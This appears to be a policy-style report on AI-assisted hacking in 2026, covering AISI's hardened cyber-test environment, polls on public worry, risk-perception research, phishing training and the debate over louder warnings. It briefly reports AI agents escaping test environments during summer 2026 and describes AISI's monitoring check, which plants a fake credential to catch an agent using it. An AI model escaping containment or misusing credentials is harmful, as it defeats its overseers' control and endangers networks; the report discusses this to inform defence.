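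AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) reports that, with the NCSC's help, AISI has since tightened internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and changed how it designs them. It was then able to resume most of its testing. To check the new monitoring, AISI could plant a fake password for a fake outside company and see whether the software stops an agent that tries to use it. Configuration mistakes are still a risk. The wrong router setting in Zero Energy affected only the simulated network, but a similar mistake at the outer edge of a test could let an agent out.

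In August Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model acts as intended). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The delay's value for containment depends on what Anthropic fixes in the meantime. Before training starts, the company could publish a list of the weaknesses it planned to fix and have an outside tester confirm which ones are gone.

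## What the public and decision-makers know

Most of what outsiders know about the escapes and break-ins of summer 2026 comes from the organisations whose agents were responsible. Staff at a few developers are also the first to see much of the evidence on AI and hacking, and everyone else depends on what those staff pass on and how accurately others repeat it.

### From the developer to the public

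The developer has the most information, including transcripts of its tests and the previously unknown flaws its models have found. It keeps unfixed flaws secret because attackers could use them. But a developer may also withhold information to protect its reputation or its lead over rivals, and someone who sees only a summary can't tell why information was left out.

Outside evaluators see more than the public does, but the developer usually decides what they can examine. METR and Redwood Research, for example, examined only one week of the Hugging Face incident. An evaluator's findings can therefore be accurate but omit the most important events.

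Government agencies also have secret intelligence but publish few figures. This secrecy protects sources and victims, but a food company, for example, can't find out whether agencies know of five attacks on similar businesses or 500.

Security staff get the most practical information about the threat, such as which behaviour to look for and which machines to disconnect. Much of it comes from companies that sell protection, and a finding can become exaggerated as other people repeat it, as CrowdStrike's 88% figure did.

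A board gets much less detail. Suppose the food company's head of security has ten minutes with the directors every three months and wants to explain AISI's Zero Energy test. Explaining the conditions that made the test easier than a real attack would take all ten minutes, so the head of security tells the directors that AI can now break into well-protected networks. They leave worried but unaware that someone watching the alerts might have stopped the attack. A head of security who is asking for a bigger budget has little reason to dwell on the test's limits.

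The public mostly sees the headline, such as the one that gave only the fastest time for Zero Energy.

Secrecy hides real attacks and makes the threat look smaller, while headlines and sales material make it look bigger. These distortions don't cancel out, because the same person can hear an exaggerated account of a laboratory test and nothing about an attack on a neighbouring business. News of an attack can also arrive late, as it did in Australia after the Medicare break-in.

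Using AI every day doesn't close the gap between public awareness and the threat. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), most people find AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer search engine, while many of the people who build it fear a catastrophe. Hacking ability is especially hard for customers to notice because safeguards block much of it. When a chatbot refuses a request to break into a network, the user can't tell from the refusal what the model could do without those safeguards.

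### Polls about hacking

Few polls ask about AI and hacking directly. The best recent one, by ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos, asked Americans to rate several possible consequences of the growth of AI. Of those polled, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). That was the highest figure among the risks ABC News reported, ahead of the loss of many jobs (65%) and human extinction (33%). Majorities in every age group and party saw a high risk of hacking, whereas Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to see a high risk of greater inequality.

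Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) reports that the poll ran from 9 to 13 October. The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins were already public, but the FBI's alert about ARTEX and the European Commission's confirmation of an AI-assisted attack came later. Most Americans were therefore worried about AI hacking before the government warned them about the autumn's attacks.

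An older poll used a different scale. Verasight's *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks* reports that 85% of US adults were concerned in the summer of 2025, with 58% very or extremely concerned and 27% only "somewhat" concerned. Respondents answered the question "How concerned are you about the following issues surrounding AI?" for a list that included "Cyberattacks with AI".

Other polls from the same autumn measured worry about AI in general. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too fast in a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago.

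| Poll | Who answered | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News, with The Washington Post and Ipsos | 2,545 US adults, October 2026 | AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% saw a high risk |
| Verasight | 1,509 US adults, July and August 2025 | Cyberattacks with AI | 85% at least somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published September 2026 | AI threatening human survival | 73% at least somewhat concerned |
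| AP-NORC, reported by Scripps News | US adults, published October 2026 | Speed of AI development | 64% said too fast |

Poll results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In polls published three weeks apart, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but only 33% saw a high risk of extinction. People can be concerned about something they think unlikely, so the 40-point gap needn't mean that anyone changed their mind. Because of the effect of wording, the fall from 85% to 73% between the two hacking polls doesn't show that people became less worried either.

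Americans seem to have a reasonable idea of where the danger comes from. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. In the known attacks, people picked the targets and AI carried out much of the hacking, though in the summer's escapes, AI agents did act on their own. The poll question covered every kind of harm, so some respondents may not have been thinking of hacking.

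#### Worry and knowledge

These polls measured worry and opinion, but none tested what people know. In Verasight's poll, 6% said they were unfamiliar with AI cyberattacks, but the other 94% may not be able to describe one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to measuring awareness, because it asked 1,320 US adults how much they had heard about AI. But someone may have heard a lot about chatbots and job losses and still not know that criminals use AI agents to search for exposed passwords.

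A better poll would include questions with right answers, such as whether AI has broken into a company network without human help in a test, in a real attack, in both or in neither. It could also cover whether people use two-factor authentication for their email and how likely they think it is that someone will break into their accounts. Without polls like that, any claim about how much the public knows about AI-assisted hacking is largely a guess. The existing evidence is also almost entirely American, so it is little guide to what people know in Britain, India or Brazil.

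People who rate hacking as a high risk when a pollster mentions it may still spend much more time worrying about work. Anthropic (2026) asked nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 about their hopes and fears for AI. Job loss was the most common fear (64%), followed by people becoming too dependent on AI to think for themselves (56%). Criminal use was also among the most common fears.

### The expectations gap

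The public was more worried than experts about AI in general, at least before the hacking advances of 2026. In surveys from 2024, Pew Research Center found that AI experts were far more positive than the public about AI's potential, including its effect on jobs. In a September 2025 interview with Wiblin, Eileen Yam, who directs the centre's research on science and society, described growing public apprehension, including a fear that AI is fundamentally uncontrollable.

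The public expects slower AI progress than people inside the industry do. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its own staff and to US adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

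According to Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary in Korean, the survey listed eight tasks, from everyday emails to a Nobel-level discovery, and asked when AI could do each as well as a skilled professional. Staff and the public gave similar answers about what AI could already do, but differed much more about later years.

The method makes the exact size of the gap uncertain. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults who had signed up for an online panel, which excludes people who don't use the internet. Half answered about 2027 and half about 2030. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% chose "don't know", and the analysis excluded them. Including them would have lowered the 39% to between 31% and 34%. The 1,334 staff couldn't choose "don't know", but they could skip questions. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the public's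 figure rose to 44%, the largest change of any item.

Anthropic's staff are also an unusual comparison group. They chose to work on AI and may own shares in a company whose value depends on rapid progress. But they use the newest models every day, often before anyone else. A wide gap between the two groups' expectations doesn't show which group is right.

The survey's main results concern discovery, productivity and jobs, so applying them to hacking takes some guesswork. If the same pattern holds, people may judge today's attacks fairly well but still prepare badly for those of 2028. A hospital buying scanners that it expects to last ten years needs to know what attackers will be able to do in 2036 as well as next month. The pattern may not hold, though, because few people have seen an unrestricted model attack a network, while anyone can watch AI write an email. The public's understanding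 could easily be further behind on hacking than on office work.

Among both staff and US workers, those who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. Sacher and colleagues therefore attribute little of the disagreement to different ideas about how the economy works. Nobody has tested whether the same is true of security, but if it is, people who learned how quickly hacking ability is growing would probably draw conclusions similar to the experts'.

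### Executives and their technical staff

Within organisations, the people who approve spending often see the risk differently from those who do the work. In one widely quoted example, Heimdal, which sells security software, reports that 29% of US executives were confident that AI risk was under control, compared with 7% of practitioners. In the UK, the figures were 18% and 11%.

The survey is weak evidence about readiness for AI-assisted attacks. It mostly concerned organisations' own use of AI tools, such as employees pasting confidential data into ChatGPT. All 1,000 respondents were IT professionals, so the "executives" were senior members of that group, not a sample of company directors. They answered through an online survey platform between 1 and 8 May 2026, and Heimdal did not weight the results. Heimdal acknowledges that the survey cannot show whether the executives or the practitioners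 were closer to the truth.

The statistics also look odd. Heimdal reports that the 7-point gap in the UK was significant at the 0.001 level, so chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a thousand surveys. But even if all 500 UK respondents had been split equally between the two groups, the standard test would give about 0.026, or one in about 40. For the much wider US gap, Heimdal reports 0.029. The company may have swapped the two countries' results or tested the full range of answers. The US figure would fit two groups of about 30 people each, in which case the 7% would be two people.

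A gap between practitioners and executives is still plausible, because practitioners see the failed updates and ignored alerts, while executives see summaries written by subordinates with a reason to make things look good. Heimdal also found that 56% of UK teams with a full view of their organisation's AI use named data leaks as a top concern, compared with 27% of teams with no view of it. The fuller view may have made those teams more worried, or teams that were already worried may have been quicker to install monitoring.

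Not all senior people are complacent. EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025) reports that top executives were on average half as worried as consumers about whether companies follow responsible AI principles, but chief executives were more concerned than their colleagues. EY sells advice on managing AI, and its survey covered much more than security. Nearly all the security leaders in the SANS survey believed attackers were already using AI.

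None of these surveys tested what directors know. A director could be confident because the company has tested its backups, or because nobody has mentioned that the backups might fail.

### How people judge unfamiliar dangers

Research on risk perception helps explain why worry and knowledge can differ so much. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed studies in which people rated the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings mostly followed expected deaths per year. Other people also considered how much dread a danger inspired, whether it could kill many people at once, and whether it was new, invisible and poorly understood.

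AI hacking is new, invisible to most people and hard to understand, so Slovic's work would predict that even people who know little about it worry a lot. That fits the 73% who saw a high risk. They could still be right. Expected losses are hard to calculate for a threat that is changing this quickly, and it is sensible to worry that many organisations could fail at once.

People also judge how common a danger is by how easily examples come to mind. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues found in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978) that people thought tornadoes, which make the news, killed more Americans than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many. Similarly, a story about an AI that escaped from a laboratory is easier to remember than one about a forgotten access key, so a company may prepare for an escape and neglect its access keys, which are the likelier danger.

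#### Optimism about one's own exposure

Someone can think a danger is serious and still not expect to be a victim. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked students to compare their chances of experiencing various events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought bad events were less likely to happen to them than to their classmates. The effect was stronger for events they thought they could control and for events with a typical victim they could clearly picture.

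Both conditions apply to hacking. The owner of a dental practice may picture the typical victim as a bank or a government department, and may believe that careful staff are enough protection. An AI agent that checks every address on the internet will check the practice's too, however minor a target it seems. *Unrealistic Optimism on Information Security Management* (Rhee, Ryu and Kim, 2012) found a similar bias among US executives in charge of information systems, who rated their own company's risk as lower than that of others.

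Harris and Hahn (2011) argue in *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events: A Cautionary Note* that some of people's apparent optimism about their own risk is a statistical effect, because most people can have a below-average risk. If one company in ten has a 40% chance of a serious attack and the other nine have a 5% chance, the average is 8.5%, and nine of the ten are correct to say they are below it. A survey could avoid the problem by asking organisations to estimate their own chance of an attack and then comparing those estimates with the share that suffer one.

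The ABC News poll may show the same pattern, since 57% thought AI was bad for society and 49% thought it was bad for them personally. Optimism could explain the difference, but so could experience, since a person may find AI useful at work and still think it harms others. The poll didn't cover people's own risk of being hacked.

### What awareness training changes

Many organisations try to turn awareness into safer behaviour by training staff to recognise phishing. The best evidence suggests this achieves little. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran a randomised experiment with more than 19,500 employees of a large US healthcare organisation, sending ten rounds of fake phishing messages over eight months. Employees who clicked received one of several kinds of training, or none.

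Trained employees were only 1.7 percentage points less likely to fall for later phishing messages. Having recently completed the organisation's compulsory annual course made no significant difference. Most people spent very little time on the training page, and many closed it at once. The content of the message mattered far more, since fewer than 2% clicked on the least convincing one and about 31% on the most convincing. An attacker can therefore easily cancel the benefit of the training by writing a more convincing message.

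*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) followed more than 14,000 employees at a large company for 15 months. Training shown after someone clicked a phishing link did not make employees more resistant, and may have made them more likely to click again. A button for reporting suspicious emails worked much better. Enough employees used it promptly for the company to spot new phishing campaigns early.

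A button for reporting suspected attacks works even if most employees miss the attack, because a few alert people can warn everyone else. The usual training needs every employee to recognize every attack. Neither would do much against an AI agent that finds an old password on the internet, since no employee has to click on anything.

Training also teaches a narrow skill, while the government warnings of 2026 were meant to change priorities. Research on frightening messages is more relevant to those warnings. *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) combined the results of many experiments, mostly on health. Strong warnings changed behaviour most when people also believed they could do something effective about the danger. When people felt helpless, strong warnings tended to make them avoid or dismiss the subject.

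A clinic with no IT staff is likely to feel helpless if an agency tells it to patch within hours. The clinic could more easily act on a request to switch on two-factor authentication this week, with a phone number to call for help. The results on health may not carry over to company boards, because a board, unlike a smoker, can hire someone to deal with the problem.

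## The argument that awareness lags behind the risk

People who want louder warnings about AI hacking usually reason roughly like this:

1. The threat is growing fast.
2. Most people and institutions believe it is smaller, or further off, than it is.
3. How well they prepare depends on what they believe.
4. Raising awareness now would therefore reduce the harm.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the three claims before it, because warnings only help if they reach people, convince them and leave them willing to act. The main statements of the argument are a 2024 essay and an open letter from August 2026.

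### Aschenbrenner's essay

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on the future of AI. In its security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, he argued that US developers were guarding secrets of national importance no better than a start-up guards ordinary software. He wrote that thousands of people knew the most important training methods, developers did almost no background checks, and a spy could pick up secrets at San Francisco parties. He forecast that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

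Aschenbrenner blamed ignorance for only part of this. His account is one of the main statements of the awareness argument, but it is largely about well-informed people who didn't prepare. He thought senior officials didn't know how weak the security was. The developers' own staff, however, said they were building something decisive for national security, and still put commercial interests ahead of security when the two conflicted. He attributed this to the competition described earlier, in which a developer that slows down alone falls behind its rivals.

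His forecast of a leak is hard to check. Nobody has publicly confirmed one on the scale he described, but a successful spy would keep it secret. Security has probably improved since 2024, when he thought developers could barely stop amateurs. Outside assessors now rate OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the level that stops criminal groups, still far short of the protection against states that he wanted.

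He wrongly expected open-weight models to fall far behind. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) calls this his clearest miss, because the best Chinese open-weight models were only about three to six months behind in mid-2026. If a rival can download a nearly equal model within months, protecting secrets only briefly delays the rival from gaining the same ability.

Dubach reviewed the essay in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (May 2026) and found that most of the examined forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track. Most of the political prescriptions remained unfulfilled, or events had gone the other way. Being right about the technology was evidently not enough to persuade governments to follow most of the essay's recommendations.

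### The open letter of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter on cyber defence. The Irish Times also lists the security company CrowdStrike and the card companies Visa and Mastercard among the signatories. They believe that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread within months, and that defenders have a limited time to use AI to fix old weaknesses first. They ask for action from four groups:

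| Group | What the signatories ask of it |
|---|---|
| Every organisation | Treat cyber defence as urgently as a live incident; fix the most dangerous weaknesses and check the fixes; demand better security in what it buys and builds, including AI-written code |
| Security companies and technology partners | Keep testing defences against frontier models; help essential services install tools; share information about attackers |
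| Governments | Coordinate the response; pay for defence where essential services can't; widen trusted access; impose costs on attackers |
| Frontier AI developers | Give defenders access to models, funding, training and practical help; make AI agents traceable; share threat assessments |

OpenAI and the other signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and announced no specific investments, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*. They want AI developers to provide "significant funding" but name no sum. They suggest that security companies measure progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work, but give no starting figures or targets. A promise of hands-on support is too vague for outsiders to check, unlike, for example, a promise to pay for a technician at each of 500 rural water utilities by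 March 2027.

Many of the requests are for money, tools and staff, so the signatories evidently don't think that awareness would be enough by itself.

### Tests without defenders

Much of the evidence that the threat is growing comes from simulated networks where nobody responds to alarms. Elze (2026) accepts in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* that Mythos Preview is very good at finding bugs, but complains that security people get excited about each new tool and forget how attackers usually get in. If a real security team would have stopped the model in the first hour, its success in a test greatly overstates the danger.

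That objection is strong for a large bank with security staff working overnight, but much weaker for a dental practice, where nobody reads alerts at night. For most small organisations, a network without defenders is fairly realistic.

The attacks of autumn 2026 are evidence that doesn't depend on tests. Three weeks before the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, Martin wrote that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws. Both can be true, because the attackers mostly used old weaknesses. According to Martin, they ran their tools on cheap open models or on closed models, using access bought from illegal resellers.

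Some forecasts go well beyond this evidence. Bridgewater's *Current Efforts Aren't Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus* (2026) reports that the hedge fund assumes a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilising attack within a year when managing its clients' money. This is an investor's judgement about an event with no close precedent, so it can't be checked against a track record. Bridgewater also reports that zero-day exploits have roughly doubled since the first open-weight models with strong hacking skills came out. But VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026 showed no increase in the number of flaws that attackers exploited quickly, though the two companies counted different things over different periods.

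The threat is therefore growing fast, both in what attackers can do and in how often they use AI. There is much less evidence that the damage is growing as quickly.

### What leaders already expect

In the surveys described earlier, security leaders and the American public both saw AI hacking as a real danger, which conflicts with the claim that most people underestimate the threat. For *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, the journalists VandeHei and Allen (2026) spoke to more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity, all of whom expected attacks on business and critical infrastructure to be constant and highly disruptive over the next 18 months.

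Specialists noticed the risk early. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"*, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron called for urgent preparation in September 2025. That was seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Someone can expect AI attacks and still be wrong about when they will come. Suppose the manager of a water utility expects AI-assisted attacks to become a serious problem around 2030, and plans to replace the utility's remote-access system in 2029. In a survey, the manager would agree that AI attacks are coming, but the plan would leave the utility exposed for more than two years to tools criminals already have.

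VandeHei and Allen also say that leaders express these fears in private but not in public. If so, small-business owners who rely on public statements will think the risk is smaller than leaders believe it is. But the two journalists chose their sources, so the fact that those sources were unanimous is weak evidence about leaders in general. They also write that the White House and Congress had paid little attention to imminent cyber risks until November. That seems too harsh on the White House, which had ordered a clearinghouse for software flaws in June.

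Bridgewater describes a slightly different problem, in which most decision-makers can't see what is happening because nobody tracks the attacks systematically. A director in that position lacks good information about the threat, which is different from having judged it to be small.

Sometimes staff know about a security problem but the people in charge don't. NCC Group's *6 takeaways from CYBERUK 2026* reports research, presented at a UK government conference, in which around 85% of people chose not to raise concerns, often because they believed it would make no difference. In a company like that, an administrator may know that the backups have never worked while the board feels safe. A director could find this out within an hour by asking to see a file restored from backup, whereas more public warnings wouldn't help much.

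### Money, staff and old systems

Even people who understand the threat, like the director of the hospital with eleven unpatched scanners, may be unable to do much about it. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, wrote in 2025 that the industry already knows how to build secure products but doesn't have enough commercial incentive to do so. NCC Group's *UK Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/2026 shows persistent risk* also urges boards to close the gap "between awareness and action". NCC Group sells security services, so it benefits when boards act.

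People who favour more warnings can reply that budgets depend on beliefs too. Somebody had to persuade the British government before it set aside £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses across the economy, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents. The government has also announced a consultation on making technology companies liable for breaches that their insecure products cause. Convincing one finance minister could therefore do more good than convincing thousands of members of the public.

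Protection depends on both awareness and resources. Suppose half of 1,000 clinics understand the threat, but only a quarter of those have someone who can act on it. Then only 125 clinics would be well protected.

- A warning campaign convinces 200 more clinics. A quarter of them can act, so 50 more are protected.
- Shared technicians visit every clinic that wants help, without a campaign. The 375 clinics that understood the threat but were stuck can now act.
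- The campaign and the technicians together protect 575 more clinics, which is 150 more than the two would add separately.

Technicians cost far more than a campaign, and real clinics wouldn't fall into such clear groups. But when a clinic needs both motivation and help to act, warnings are most effective where help is available. They are also more effective for tasks that need little help, such as turning on two-factor authentication.

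### Fatigue and fatalism

Warnings can also do harm. In October 2026 Axios reported that AI companies expected a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, within 6 to 12 months and were rehearsing for "the day after". *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) places these exercises in a thirty-year tradition of cyber-disaster scenarios. In one scenario, which RAND published in 1996, Iran launches devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. The US is now at war with Iran, and Lawson considers cyberattacks the least effective of Iran's responses so far.

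The suspected Iranian attacks on Minnesota's water systems partly fit that view, because they reached the water supply but did limited damage. People who have heard warnings of imminent blackouts for decades have some reason to stop listening.

Dramatic warnings can also distract from ordinary work. Lawson (2026) argues in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* that stories of high-tech doom in the late 1990s helped distract the US from the growing danger of terrorism. In *Secure What Is Already Here*, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute (2026) complains that nobody from cyber security or incident response was in the room at a September briefing where scientists warned US senators about the dangers of AI to humanity.

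*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a contest between nations makes a dangerous contest more likely. A government that believes its rival is about to steal or build a decisive weapon may invest in attacking the rival instead of defending its own hospitals.

These are good reasons to be careful about how to warn people, but weaker reasons to say nothing. Lawson's history shows that many predictions of disaster were wrong, but not that companies would have been better defended without them. The research on fear described earlier found that strong warnings worked best when people believed they could do something effective. VandeHei and Allen's sources expect cyber disruption to become "like weather", which might leave a clinic manager thinking nobody can prevent it. The NCSC's finding that good practice could have stopped nearly everything it has seen gives the same manager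 a reason to try. Even Aschenbrenner, who is not a cautious writer, warned against fatalism, pointing out that developers only need to improve their security faster than China increases its spying.

### Who profits from the warnings

AI developers build and sell the models that make hacking easier, and they would also earn money if governments paid for every hospital and water utility to use AI for defence. The August signatories ask governments to fund cyber defence and to give essential services access to defensive AI, which several of the signatories sell.

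Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, made the same accusation when he called the announcement of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI later offered its own restricted hacking model on similar terms, according to Stuff's *Anthropic's Mythos breaks the cybersecurity myth* (2026). Aschenbrenner also gained a financial interest soon after his essay came out, when he founded Situational Awareness in September 2024, an investment firm that bets on the growth of AI.

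Responding to the August letter, JB Branch of the campaign group Public Citizen argued that a threat serious enough to need urgent government action also justifies binding rules and independent oversight of the companies that create it (Common Dreams, *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*). That is a fair point against signatories who promised nothing measurable, although The Irish Times notes that some AI developers have recently asked governments to regulate them. Vighi (2026) goes further in *Preparedness*, suggesting that preparing for an AI-driven crisis may protect the economic system that created the risk.

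A financial interest doesn't make a warning false, but it is a good reason to look for the same warning from people who don't have that interest. There are plenty of them:

- The NCSC sells no AI. In December 2024, 16 months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it called the risks facing the UK "widely underestimated" and saw signs of a widening gap between those risks and the country's ability to handle them (NCSC's *Risk facing UK "widely underestimated"*).
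- The Five Eyes agencies, the Financial Stability Board, the European Systemic Risk Board and the US National Academies all warned about AI and hacking in 2026.
- AISI, which tests the models, doesn't profit from selling them.

These bodies have interests in the matter. A security agency that warns of a threat may get a bigger budget, and AISI needs developers' cooperation to run its tests. Bridgewater doesn't sell hacking models or defences against them, but an investor can profit if others come to share its view of the future. The Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence, who thinks the country may face something as dramatic as Covid, holds a chair named after Google's AI company DeepMind. Still, so many bodies with different interests are unlikely to have invented the same danger.

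Developers' self-interest is a bigger problem when they recommend a remedy. An organisation can follow the NCSC's main advice without buying a frontier model. The August letter includes some of the same basics but puts much more emphasis on AI. A utility with a small budget would do well to carry out the NCSC's advice first.

Whether people heed a warning also depends on who gives it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described a "crisis of trust" in which ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of trying to cheat them (quoted in Willison, 2026). If he is right, people may treat an AI developer's warning mainly as a sales pitch. A small business might take the same warning more seriously from its insurer, or from a nearby firm that has just lost its order database.

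### The year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent years fixing them. When 1 January 2000 passed quietly, many people decided the danger had never been real. Dash (2026) argues in *Y2K 2.0* that they were wrong, because technical experts around the world had prevented the worst failures.

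Successful preparation can therefore look like a false alarm, and the same could happen with AI attacks. Even if Bridgewater's one-in-three estimate is right, there is a two-in-three chance that no such attack will happen within the year, and many people would then conclude that Bridgewater had exaggerated.

But a quiet outcome doesn't prove that the preparation worked. Countries such as Italy spent much less on the year 2000 problem than the US did and also had few serious failures. They may have benefited from software that had been fixed elsewhere, or the danger may have been smaller than many feared.

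The comparison with the year 2000 bug fails in several ways. Everyone knew the date and the type of mistake in advance, but Dash points out that today nobody knows which systems have the dangerous flaws or when the attacks will come. Unlike the year 2000 bug, attackers look for the programs that somebody forgot to fix, and they try something else when one method stops working. The year 2000 work also had an end, whereas programmers add new flaws to software every day.

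Preparation for AI attacks can also cause disruption that the public notices. Most of the large outages of November 2026 seem to have come from organisations trying to secure their systems, according to VandeHei and Allen, whose sources expect more outages. A bank customer who can't pay for groceries because of a rushed security update may conclude that the security work does more harm than the attacks it is meant to prevent.

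Persistent attacks make it easier to tell good preparation from a false alarm. Suppose that over a year attackers disrupt 3% of rural water utilities with outside monitoring and 12% of similar utilities still waiting for it. The monitoring probably helped. If they instead disrupt 1% of both groups, either the monitoring was useless or few attackers were interested.

### A narrower version of the argument

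The argument is wrong if it means that most people haven't noticed the threat. It also doesn't explain the weak security at AI developers, whose staff have known about the danger longer than almost anyone. A narrower version is easier to defend:

People who run small organisations, including clinics and local utilities, probably underestimate how soon cheap automated attacks will find weaknesses that nobody used to have time to look for. If somebody they trust explained this, named one or two tasks to do first and offered help, more of them would finish those tasks in time to avoid a serious attack.

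This version of the argument is about timing and people's own exposure. Existing polls hardly measure either, so the evidence supports saying, at most, that it is probably true. The best support is indirect and comes from research on people's optimism about their own risk.

When organisations lack money or are waiting for a supplier, the people to convince are the ministers, legislators and regulators who can fund them or change the rules. Most of these officials have heard that AI can hack, but they may be less aware that many of the organisations they keep warning have nobody who could follow the advice.

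A government agency could test the narrower version by finding 2,000 small businesses whose remote login pages are open to the whole internet and dividing them at random into four groups of 500. One group would get a warning, another an offer of free help by phone, another both, and the last nothing. A month later, the agency could scan the pages again. If the businesses that got both closed many more pages than those that got only the offer of help, a lack of awareness was part of the problem. If the two groups closed about the same number, the businesses mainly needed help.
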